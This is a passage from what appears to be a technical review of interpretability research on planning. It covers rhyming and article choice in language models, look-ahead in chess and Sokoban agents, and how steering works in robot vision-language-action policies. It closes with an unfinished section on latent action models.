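Pochinkov and colleagues define a model as planning at the scale of a paragraph if researchers can decode the paragraph's content from the model's activations before the model writes it. This definition lets researchers test for planning without a theory of how it works. They acknowledge that a complex enough probe could infer plans that aren't there, and that a probe's failure to find a plan doesn't rule one out.

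Hanna and Ameisen reject this definition as too broad. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its future tokens are easy to decode, but it doesn't need to plan any of them. They reserve "latent planning" for a representation that causes the model to produce a particular later word or concept and also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". The representation would then cause the later word but probably not shape the one in between, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

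Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between individual features, the components into which an auxiliary network splits a model's activations, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. Some features point towards a later word but affect the output only when the model writes that word, which they call improvisation. For planning, they require that suppressing the feature earlier removes the later word from the output and also changes the next word and at least one other word before the later one.

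Dong and colleagues left open whether the representations they found influence the answer. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on the same animal task. After training the probes, they took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden states at the last token of one prompt into the other, at every layer. In every model they tested, the story's animal changed less than 30% of the time, and it switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of Dong and colleagues' models in the test, was affected more often than the others.

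The result is strong evidence that the last token's state doesn't determine the animal by itself, but weaker evidence that the model has no plan. The model could still recover the original animal from the unpatched part of the prompt, or hold a plan in the states at several earlier tokens. Hanna and Ameisen's own experiments, on word agreement and rhyme, therefore intervene on features that represent the planned word or sound.

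They also found little sign in the stories that the model had prepared for the animal. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and nothing before "fox" suits a fox better than a cat. The model could have picked the animal only when it reached that word. Even then, a probe at the end of the prompt would beat chance as long as the opening sentence made some animals more likely than others.

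## Intervention: whether language models use the words they have planned

Planning helps a language model write a rhyming couplet. The second line has to rhyme with the first and also make sense, which is easier if the model chooses the last word early. If a hidden state represents that word before the line begins, researchers can change the state and check whether the ending changes and whether the words leading up to it change too.

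### A rhyme word at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the computation behind "rabbit" took place at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that rhymed and fit only when it reached the end of the line.

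To see this they had to break the model's activations into readable parts. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each position separately. A single neuron in an MLP usually responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input by way of a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero on any given input:

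z = f(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ′ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input, z is the list of feature activations, f is an activation function and ĥ′ approximates the MLP's output. Because few features are active at once, each tends to stand for one thing. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and the words whose scores it raises. Lindsey and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features.

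A feature circuit shows how these features affect one another on a single prompt. The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoders, add an error term for what the transcoders fail to reproduce, and freeze the model's attention patterns from that prompt. Each feature then depends linearly on the earlier ones, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much one feature directly adds to another. But the circuit doesn't show why the model attended where it did, and the error terms have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat each circuit as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features in the original model.

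In the carrot couplet, the word "it" activated features for rhymes such as "-it" and "-eet", which in turn activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the suppression changed the middle of the line as well as its last word. The middle may have changed because, in the circuit for the word "like", the "rabbit" features fed into features that are active before comparisons such as "like a".

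The researchers also suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features while injecting a "green" feature they had found in another poem. They tried this at one position at a time, and it affected the last word only at the line break. Suppression could hardly have had an effect elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. The test is still informative because injecting "green" elsewhere had no effect either.

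To see whether this held beyond one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The 70% figure doesn't measure whether the rest of the line leads up to that word. In another published example, the second line of a verse about a chatbot becomes "who tried to be helpful and green", which does little to prepare for "green". The injections also show that a word at the line break can control the ending, but not that the model normally puts one there. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder missed them or the model didn't plan.

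### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" only when a representation has both of the effects seen in the carrot couplet. The representation must cause the later word, which they call forward planning, and make the words leading up to it fit, which they call backward planning.

The researchers tested five open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the first task, the context leading to the planned noun is just the article before it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it must already have worked out the noun, or at least the noun's first sound. The dataset had 458 such descriptions, of which 105 called for "an".

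Every model got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but a model can do that without planning by defaulting to "a", the more common article. The two smallest models answered "a" every time. Only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time. The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task about animals leaving a group, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

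Hanna and Ameisen built transcoder circuits for these prompts and found features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", already active at the word "is". When a model had answered correctly, setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When it had answered incorrectly, boosting them to five times their normal strength sharply raised the probability of "an", even in the models with four and eight billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect where the right answer was "a", so the planned noun seems to matter mainly when the model has to override its default.

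Boosting the direction for "accountant" could have raised "an" directly, without any planning, if that direction happened to resemble the output direction for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features while they changed the planning ones. The effects became much weaker, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. The planned noun must therefore act largely through intermediate features, such as those that raise the score of "a" or "an".

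A second worry is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, though this is less plausible for "is 1", where the same interventions worked. The results did not extend to every language. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and changing them had little effect. In Chinese, the noun determines which measure word comes before it, as "bread" calls for "loaf" in English. Swapping the planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word up to 52% of the time, but the test used only ten sentences.

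Even when a model has learned to choose the article from the noun, representing the noun leads it to produce an article first only in some settings. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same noun features during ordinary children's stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

The same models planned much less when they wrote verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines on subjects from food to mortality. The largest of the five produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time. When the larger models rhymed successfully, their circuits showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These led the model to attend to the end of the first line and bring forward features for its rhyme, which raised the scores of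 rhyming words.

To test for forward planning, the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is a fair rate given that they rhyme only 60% of the time without the intervention.

Backward planning is harder to measure, because almost any line can end in many ways. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from each steered line and from the model's original line, then had the model finish both while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have completed the rhyme more often from that line, but it did so about equally often from both. Steering changed the middle of the line, by more than random sampling would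 in the two largest models, but the new words suited the new rhyme no better than the original ones.

The experiment may have missed some planning for two reasons. First, the automatic rule for finding rhyme features caught only some of them, so the original rhyme was probably still partly present. Second, a rhyme sound needs less preparation than a particular word, because more sentences can end in an "-ight" word such as "night", "light" or "sight" than in "rabbit".

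In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for one specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". They boosted such features at the start of sentences from children's stories. Sometimes the model built a phrase around the word, as in "had a recurring dream". Even with the largest model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, had a suitable lead-up to it and made sense.

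Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to learn to prepare for a word separately in each kind of context. Ordinary text requires choosing "an" far more often than leading up to a rhyme. Teacher forcing, to which Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failures on star graphs, may add to the problem. A model that fails to predict "an" in training receives the correct "an" anyway, so it never has to continue from its own mistake.

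### Where the rhyme is stored and where it is read

Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan was present at the line break, while Qwen-3 seemed to retrieve the rhyme late in the line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared these two arrangements in 14 open models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

As a control, they first trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token a model would produce several positions later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme word came eight tokens after the line break on average, a probe at the line break did far better. It also beat probes at later positions in the second line, even though those were closer to the rhyme. This advantage was clear in the largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models but indistinguishable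 from zero in the smaller ones. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

The control shows that hidden states don't generally reveal words that far ahead. But it can't show that the hidden state at the line break contains a plan, because a couplet's ending depends on a word the model has just read. A state that only copied the sound of that word would also let a probe predict the rhyme.

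Ma and Rui patched hidden states to test whether the models used the information the probes had detected. In one pair of prompts, the first line was "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or the same line ending in "fear", and both versions continued with "and hoped that". They ran the "fright" version, replaced the hidden state at one position with the state from the "fear" version, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". One rhyming line ended "someone would appear". They used five pairs of prompts and drew 20 samples for each.

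In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30 of 62. At about the same depth, replacing the state at the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of the lines. In every other model, changing the line break at any single layer had almost no effect, even where a probe could read the rhyme there. The contrast remained when Ma and Rui replaced the states at all layers at once:

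| Model | Rhyme redirected from the last word | Rhyme redirected from the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, which are the parallel lookups in an attention step. At the line break, three of these heads attended almost entirely to the last word of the first line. Replacing the outputs of the top three did almost nothing, but replacing all five redirected 46% of the lines. In a stricter test, they changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This redirected 57% of the lines, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

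With only five pairs of prompts, the 63% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far larger than that margin. Steering vectors built from much more data gave the same pattern. The near-zero results in the other models fit the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3. If a model goes back to the first line's last word when it needs a rhyme, overwriting the line break leaves the information at that word intact. These results do not prove that the line break contributes nothing when it and the last word indicate the same rhyme.

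For Gemma-3-27B, the experiment establishes only forward planning, because Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme and their prompts already supplied the first few words of the second line. It is still unclear whether the model shapes its line to suit the rhyme stored at the line break. It is also unclear why this model differs from the others, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and Gemma-3-12B belongs to the same family.

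### Planning in every model, or almost none

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a much broader conclusion. They tested 23 open models with one to 32 billion parameters and describe planning as a universal mechanism, present in even the smallest.

They used steering vectors, which need no transcoder, and built them from 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To steer a model from one sound to another, they added 1.5 times the difference between its average states for the two sounds. They added this at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and used whichever position and layer worked best. Without steering, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except for the models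 that were weakest at rhyming, the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the original one without steering.

Ma and Rui disagree with Maar and colleagues partly about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues take successful steering at the last word as evidence that the model represents its coming rhyme there. Ma and Rui get the same effect but describe the model as conditioning on a word it has read. Changing the state at "wing" may only change the information the model later retrieves about the word it must rhyme with. The new rhyme would then appear whether the model had planned or improvised it, so steering at the last word can't distinguish planning from improvisation.

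The evidence for backward planning comes from a different measure. Maar and colleagues took second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the ending. For example, they measured how often a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" still ended the line with "trick" or a word that rhymes with it. If the model had chosen the rhyme only when it reached the last word, the rest of the line should favour that rhyme no more than any other. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance.

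The objection about the last word does not apply to this test, but the subject of the poem may account for some of the effect. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line on the same subject can easily lead to "light" regardless of sound. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often the other rhymes appeared, which does not remove that influence. They also measured the effect on steered lines, where the first line stays the same and only the vector changes. That is a better comparison, though a vector averaged from lines ending in "-ight" could also carry some information about their usual subjects.

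Their second task, which doesn't involve rhyme, uses questions with paired noun answers, such as "eye" and "heart", where one noun takes "an" and the other "a". They steered the model at the question mark, which changed the noun in the answer and affected the words before it, including the article. The result supports Hanna and Ameisen's finding, though the method is cruder and the intervention comes earlier in the text.

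The two groups still disagree about couplets, but their tests differ in how strong an effect they need. Maar and colleagues test whether a line favours its rhyme more than chance would predict, and over a thousand couplets even a slight tendency can be enough. Hanna and Ameisen test whether changing the rhyme makes the new line measurably better suited to it, using an intervention that captures only some of the relevant features. Models of this size seem most likely to have a weak tendency to lead up to the rhyme, which would pass the first test but could easily fail the second.

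### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani and colleagues applied their stricter criterion to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Under this criterion, suppressing a feature must remove the later word and also change the words before it. Given the carrot line, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no feature that met the criterion at any point in the line. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Gemma-2-2B therefore arrived at a rhyme similar to Claude 3.5 Haiku's by improvising.

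On short programming problems, the same model seemed to plan in some cases and improvise in others. Of 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left the rest unclassified because, for example, a later word already appeared in the prompt or the suppression reduced the output to nonsense.

In the most convincing example, the model had to write code to find the largest number that a list of digits can form. Just before its first line of code, a feature for "sort" was active, and the model then wrote "digits.sort()". Suppressing that feature made the model begin with "max_num =" instead, and it never sorted the digits and got the wrong answer.

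Another example shows that the criterion can be too loose. Asked to find the n-th tetrahedral number, the model used the correct formula, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace its plan for the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" near the start of the instruction. At that point the model has not yet read what to find, so the feature can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature led the model to a wrong, recursive solution, but any disturbance to how the model reads the instruction might do the same.

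The base version, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the "2" and for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The comparison is small, and it favours the tuned model because they selected only problems that the tuned model could solve.

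### How far ahead a plan reaches

In the "accountant" task, the planned word is two words away, and the plan shapes only the article in between. The "sort" feature in Gemma-2-2B acts over about the same distance. The specific-word features in Qwen-3 sometimes produced two or three words leading up to the planned word.

Experiments on rhyme extend the range of planning to a line of verse. In Ma and Rui's published examples from several models, the new rhyme is between the sixth and ninth word of the second line, which roughly indicates how many words ahead the state at Gemma-3-27B's line break must influence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break. But suppressing the plan for "rabbit" left "His hunger was" unchanged, so the experiment shows dependence on the plan only from "like", three words before "rabbit". Injecting some words changed the line from its first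 word, but the injected signal was artificially strong. None of these experiments demonstrates a plan that spans several sentences.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for the planned word were active only at the line break, unlike a goal such as "go to red" that an agent keeps active at every step. A transformer does not have to carry the features forward, because every later position can attend back to the line break.

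Separate features seem to mark when the line should end. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the features that detect an approaching line end, all but the smallest Qwen-3 model produced a rhyme more than two words early. When they suppressed the features for the line end itself, the models kept writing past the rhyme. These features act roughly like an option's termination condition, although they signal the end of any line of verse, whatever word is planned.

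## Probes and interventions in models trained on games and robot demonstrations

Researchers can check a plan decoded from a model against many later steps in a chess game or robot task, because the record includes what the player or robot went on to do. These sequences are much longer than a line of verse, in which a language model has about eight words to prepare a rhyme.

### Player skill in a chess-playing language model

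In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small transformers on about 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models learned only to predict the next character and were never given the board or the players' ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, almost always made legal moves and beat the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting in about 70% of games.

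Linear probes could read the contents of each square from this model's hidden states with about 99% accuracy. The model also used this internal board to choose its moves. When Karvonen subtracted the direction for one piece to erase it from the internal board, the share of the model's moves that were legal without that piece rose from roughly 40% to about 90%. The internal board describes only the current position, whereas a player's skill affects the whole game.

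Estimating a player's skill helps a model predict the next move. A strong player whose queen is under attack nearly always moves it, while a beginner sometimes overlooks the threat, so each move is evidence about the player. This is the Bayesian argument of Xie and colleagues, with skill as the latent concept. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, leaving out everyone in between. Well into a game, the probe was right about 90% of the time, considerably more often than the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

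To test whether the model used its estimate of player skill, Karvonen built a steering vector from the difference between games by strong and weak players and added it to the model's states as it played. From the normal starting position, adding the vector raised the win rate only from about 70% to 72%, but subtracting it cut the rate to about 12%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from about 17% to 43%. Random moves look like a weak player's, so a good predictor should continue with weak moves. The vector seems to have overridden the model's estimate that the player was weak.

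One fixed vector can't supply the right move in thousands of different positions, so the model must already have been able to play better than it did. However, skill is a weak example of temporal abstraction because, although it lasts the whole game, it has no subgoal and never gives way to something else. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model carries its estimate of skill from move to move or recomputes it each time.

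### Look-ahead in networks trained to win

Researchers have found more specific plans in game-playing networks whose training rewarded planning. One is the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself and normally combines the network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

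"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. In each, the best line of play began with a move by Leela, a reply by the opponent and another move by Leela. The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch a single square, replacing its hidden state with the one from a run on a slightly altered board where the original first move was no longer best. Patching most squares had little effect. But patching the square where Leela's second move would land often made the network much less likely to choose the right first move, even though the second move would come only after the opponent's reply.

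Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that moved information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first, and disabling it worsened the network's choice of move. A small probe could predict Leela's second move from the network's hidden states with 92% accuracy. The results show that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose the present one, but the positions were chosen because they had one clearly best line, and the later move is only two turns away.

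In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans that covered more steps. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. It learned from rewards alone, without a built-in search or a model of the game.

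The network's state kept the layout of the grid, so Bush and colleagues could train linear probes on one square at a time. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". Because the labels depended on all the agent's later moves, the predictions for all the squares together mapped the routes the agent and the boxes would take. These probes did much better than probes trained on the visible board.

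They then built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the agent's hidden states for certain squares to write the long route into its plan. The agent usually took the long route, which it rarely did when they added random directions instead. When they made the agent wait a few steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait, and it solved more puzzles. A planned route for a box covers a series of moves and ends when the box reaches its square, so it is close to an extended action with a subgoal.

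Neither result shows that imitation alone is enough to produce such plans. The Sokoban agent earned its largest reward for finishing a puzzle, so training favoured any internal computation that helped it avoid a push that made the puzzle unsolvable ten moves before the end. A next-step predictor gets no such reward. Leela is a less clear case because its network does imitate in a narrow sense, learning to match the move probabilities that the engine's own search produced during self-play. But that search looks many moves ahead and improves as the network does, whereas a predictor trained on human games learns from many moves that nobody calculated. Better evidence about imitation comes from models that only predict recorded behaviour, such as the navigation model in which Kobayashi and colleagues decoded subgoals.

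### How fast and how high a robot moves

Most vision-language-action models, a type of robot policy, also learn by imitation. Researchers take a model pretrained on images and text and train it further on recorded demonstrations, usually of people operating a robot by remote control. Some newer policies first learn from latent actions, which are codes inferred from video. The finished model receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands. Many experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

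Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for ordinary words inside these policies. The MLP in each layer of a transformer produces a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) · w_i

Unlike the weights a_i, the vectors w_i don't depend on the input. Passing a w_i directly through the model's output layer shows which words it makes more likely. The researchers grouped vectors that made words such as "fast", "slow" or "up" more likely, and steered the robot by setting their weights a_i to a constant.

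In tests of OpenVLA, a policy with seven billion parameters, on ten long LIBERO tasks, activating "fast" vectors moved the robot's hand about 28% further on average than activating "slow" ones. The effect of "up" vectors came almost entirely from the later layers.

They also fine-tuned π0-FAST, a policy with three billion parameters, on a real arm. In one task, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and the 75 demonstrations varied in how high the person lifted it. The instructions didn't mention height, but activating "low" vectors produced the lowest paths. Activating "high" vectors made little difference. In a second task, "slow" vectors shortened the predicted movements, while "fast" vectors also had little effect. The arm carried out only the unsteered predictions in the speed test, so the result doesn't show how it would have moved over a whole task under steering.

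These interventions change how the robot moves while it does the same task. The robot kept to a low path for the whole carry, but Häon and colleagues held the vectors at a fixed value, so the effect would have lasted even if the model represented only the robot's current height.

### Features that change at key moments

A feature for a sub-task should switch on when the sub-task begins and off when it ends. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched for features that changed at such moments in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*. Like the transcoders used on language models, a sparse autoencoder uses a few active features, but it reconstructs a hidden state rather than an MLP's output.

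They first picked out key moments from the path of the robot's hand, without using the features, by finding the smallest set of points that, joined by straight lines, stayed close to the whole path. Then they grouped similar moments within each task, such as approaching an object, grasping it or letting it go. They scored each feature by how closely its activity around these moments matched a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. A step up at the grasp, for example, could mark the start of carrying.

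Jin and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring features in OpenVLA's last layer one at a time, and average success on LIBERO fell from 68.0% to 48.8%. Removing features that were just very active during the task lowered it only to about 64%, and removing random ones had almost no effect. The timing of a feature's activity therefore helped identify features the policy needed. But a step up in activity shows only that the feature changed within a short window around the event. The feature could switch off long before the sub-task ended, and the ranking does not separate steps from pulses.

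The features didn't seem to belong to particular sub-tasks either, since removing features chosen for one task hurt other tasks almost equally. The effects were even less specific in π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence with a large vision-language part and a smaller network, the action expert, that produces the motor commands. Removing single features from the vision-language part barely mattered. In the action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature cut the success rate to nearly zero, whichever ranking method the researchers used. This shows that the robot can't move properly without the feature, but not what the feature represents.

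With gentler changes, the robot moved differently but still succeeded in all 50 trials. Amplifying one action-expert feature by half raised a bowl's highest point by 6.1 cm on one task, and amplifying another raised it by 7.2 cm on a second. The first feature came from the random sample, not the event ranking. Jin and colleagues also tested a real robot told to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing certain features left its hand further from the correct chips, but the team couldn't reliably make it choose the other colour. They found it even harder to induce a new behaviour with a single feature, because the robot must coordinate many actions as the scene changes.

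### Choosing what the robot does

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, got much closer to this kind of control by changing how π0.5 represented its instruction. They used ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so the images alone don't reveal which task the robot should do. When they replaced each instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 attempts.

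Next they compared the hidden states under the real instruction with those under the filler, averaged the difference over the instruction's words, and added this one direction to an early layer of the vision-language part. π0.5 now completed the intended task in 113 of 150 attempts, against 139 with the real instruction. A random direction of the same size gave 6, and a direction taken from another task gave 2. In other models a single direction wasn't always enough, so they added a separate difference at each word position:

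| Model | Filler only | Filler plus edit | Filler plus random edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 75% | 4% | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 52% | 0% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 56% | 3% | 96% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 93% | 10% | 91% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 27% | 20% | 100% |

This is good evidence that in π0.5 the direction only selects a goal and the pretrained policy supplies the movements, because one fixed direction can't contain every motor command for opening a drawer or moving a bowl.

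But the goal in this experiment is the whole instructed task. An instruction normally stays in the input throughout the episode, and the edit takes its place, so the model never has to infer the goal from earlier behaviour or remember it. The experiment also doesn't select one sub-task, such as "reach for the handle", and then the next. Grant and colleagues computed each direction from successful runs in the same scene and didn't test whether it could override a conflicting instruction.

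*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to controlling a sub-task, by changing which object a robot reaches for. The robot runs a policy called MolmoAct2. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction and a strength. This suits a concept like "banana" better than a quantity like the position of the robot's hand, which varies in three dimensions. The paper therefore uses features that each cover a small space of, say, three dimensions, so that a feature can record both how strongly it is present and where in that space the current state lies.

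In the redirection test, two objects stood at opposite ends of a table and the instruction named one of them. The researchers changed as few features as possible to redirect the predicted movement toward the other. They did this at the noun in the instruction, in the part of the image stream from an outside camera, and at a late position from which the model reads out its action. They then changed the chosen features in new episodes and measured how much of the effect of swapping the whole hidden state this reproduced.

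At the late position, one three-dimensional feature reproduced 99.7% of the effect, and one ordinary feature reproduced 98.2%. At the noun, the new method used 2.15 features on average to reproduce 83.8% of the effect, while the ordinary method used 3.50 to reproduce 81.9%. Each new feature holds three numbers, so the new method changed more numbers in total. On the image, the new method again used fewer features but reproduced less of the effect, 84.6% against 97.3%. The main advantage of multi-dimensional features in this test is therefore that there are fewer of them to interpret.

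Both methods changed where the robot was heading, not just its speed or height. But the test scores only the first block of predicted actions, so it shows the start of a reach towards the other object, not a completed grasp.

The researchers also found a feature associated with recovering from failure, a behaviour with several steps. They used the feature to trace the training data behind recovery, and report that masking fewer than 1.4% of the training tokens was enough to remove the behaviour. This is strong evidence that the feature identifies the relevant demonstrations, but weaker evidence that it controls recovery while the robot acts, because the intervention changed what the policy learned.

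### Replaying a task from its hidden states

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues changed behaviour the most, but it reveals less about the policy's internal goals. They recorded the hidden states of π0.5's action expert during one task and wrote them back in, step by step, while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the direction of the robot's movements matched the recorded task better than the instructed one. The robot completed the instructed task in 2.6% of episodes. The same kind of intervention had a weaker effect in some other models. In SmolVLA, the movements matched the recorded task better in 52.1% of episodes.

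Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm, moving the recorded object 10 to 15 cm from its original position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the original position and closed its hand even when nothing was there. They conclude that the policy has learned motor programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

The intervention could explain this result. It overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at every action position, which left the model almost nothing to compute. π0.5 generates actions by refining random noise. With the original noise, the overwritten states reproduced the original action exactly, and the test on the real arm reused that noise. The arm was therefore more or less playing back its recorded commands, and would have missed the moved object whatever the hidden states represented. Without the intervention, the same policy reached the object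 in its new place.

There is separate evidence that these policies depend too much on position. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from at least 92% to at most 38%. But this drop doesn't show that the policy stores a complete path in its hidden states.

A control that shuffled the recorded steps is more informative about duration. In one set of simulated episodes, replaying the states in order made the robot's movements match the recorded task every time, and replaying them in random order still did so 87% of the time. Much of the effect must therefore come from something the steps have in common. This could be a representation of the task that lasts throughout the episode, or it could be that most of the recorded movements headed for the same side of the table.

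### Actions predicted in blocks

Many robot policies predict a fixed block of future actions each time they run. OpenVLA predicts one action at a time, OpenVLA-OFT predicts 8, GR00T N1.5 predicts 16, and π0.5 and SmolVLA predict 50. Grant and colleagues recorded their real robot arm at 15 steps per second, so a block of 50 actions covers about 3.3 seconds, which can be long enough for the arm to reach an object.

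Each run of the policy produces a block of 50 actions, so intervening on a single run can change several seconds of movement, even if no representation lasts from one run to the next. A block that the robot carries out in full resembles an option with a fixed length, like "keep moving right for five steps". But engineers chose the length, so the block ends after 50 actions whether or not the robot has grasped a cup, for example. A learned sub-task should end at the grasp, which may fall in the middle of a block.

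The hidden states within a block differ from one another. Grant and colleagues replaced the states in π0.5's action expert with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. The robot succeeded 90% of the time without any replacement, 81% when they reconstructed each of the 50 positions separately, and only 3% when they gave every position the same averaged reconstruction. They interpret the differences between states as information about the phase of the movement, such as approaching or finishing. But the policy would need different states at different positions anyway to output 50 different actions.

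To tell whether a feature represents a lasting sub-task or just a long block of predicted actions, researchers need to follow it over several runs of the policy and check that it switches off when the robot reaches its subgoal, wherever in a block that happens. They could test whether a new subgoal persists by changing the feature for one run and then leaving the policy alone. If the robot returns to its old target when the policy predicts the next block, the feature controlled only the current movement.

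Grant and colleagues tested the timing of a different intervention by removing features from GR00T N1.5 during only part of an episode. Removing them early lowered the success rate by 29.7 percentage points, compared with 30.5 for removing them throughout. Removing them only in the middle or only at the end lowered it by about 14 points. The model may set a lasting subgoal at the start and depend less on these features afterwards. An early mistake would produce the same pattern without such a subgoal, because it leaves the arm in an unfamiliar position with the whole task still to do.

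## Latent action models: recovering actions from unlabelled video

Most robot policies, including OpenVLA, learn from demonstrations that include motor commands. Far more video exists without these commands, such as cooking clips and recordings of computer games. A latent action model learns a short code for what changed between two observations, and researchers use these codes in place of the missing actions.

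### Two networks and a narrow code

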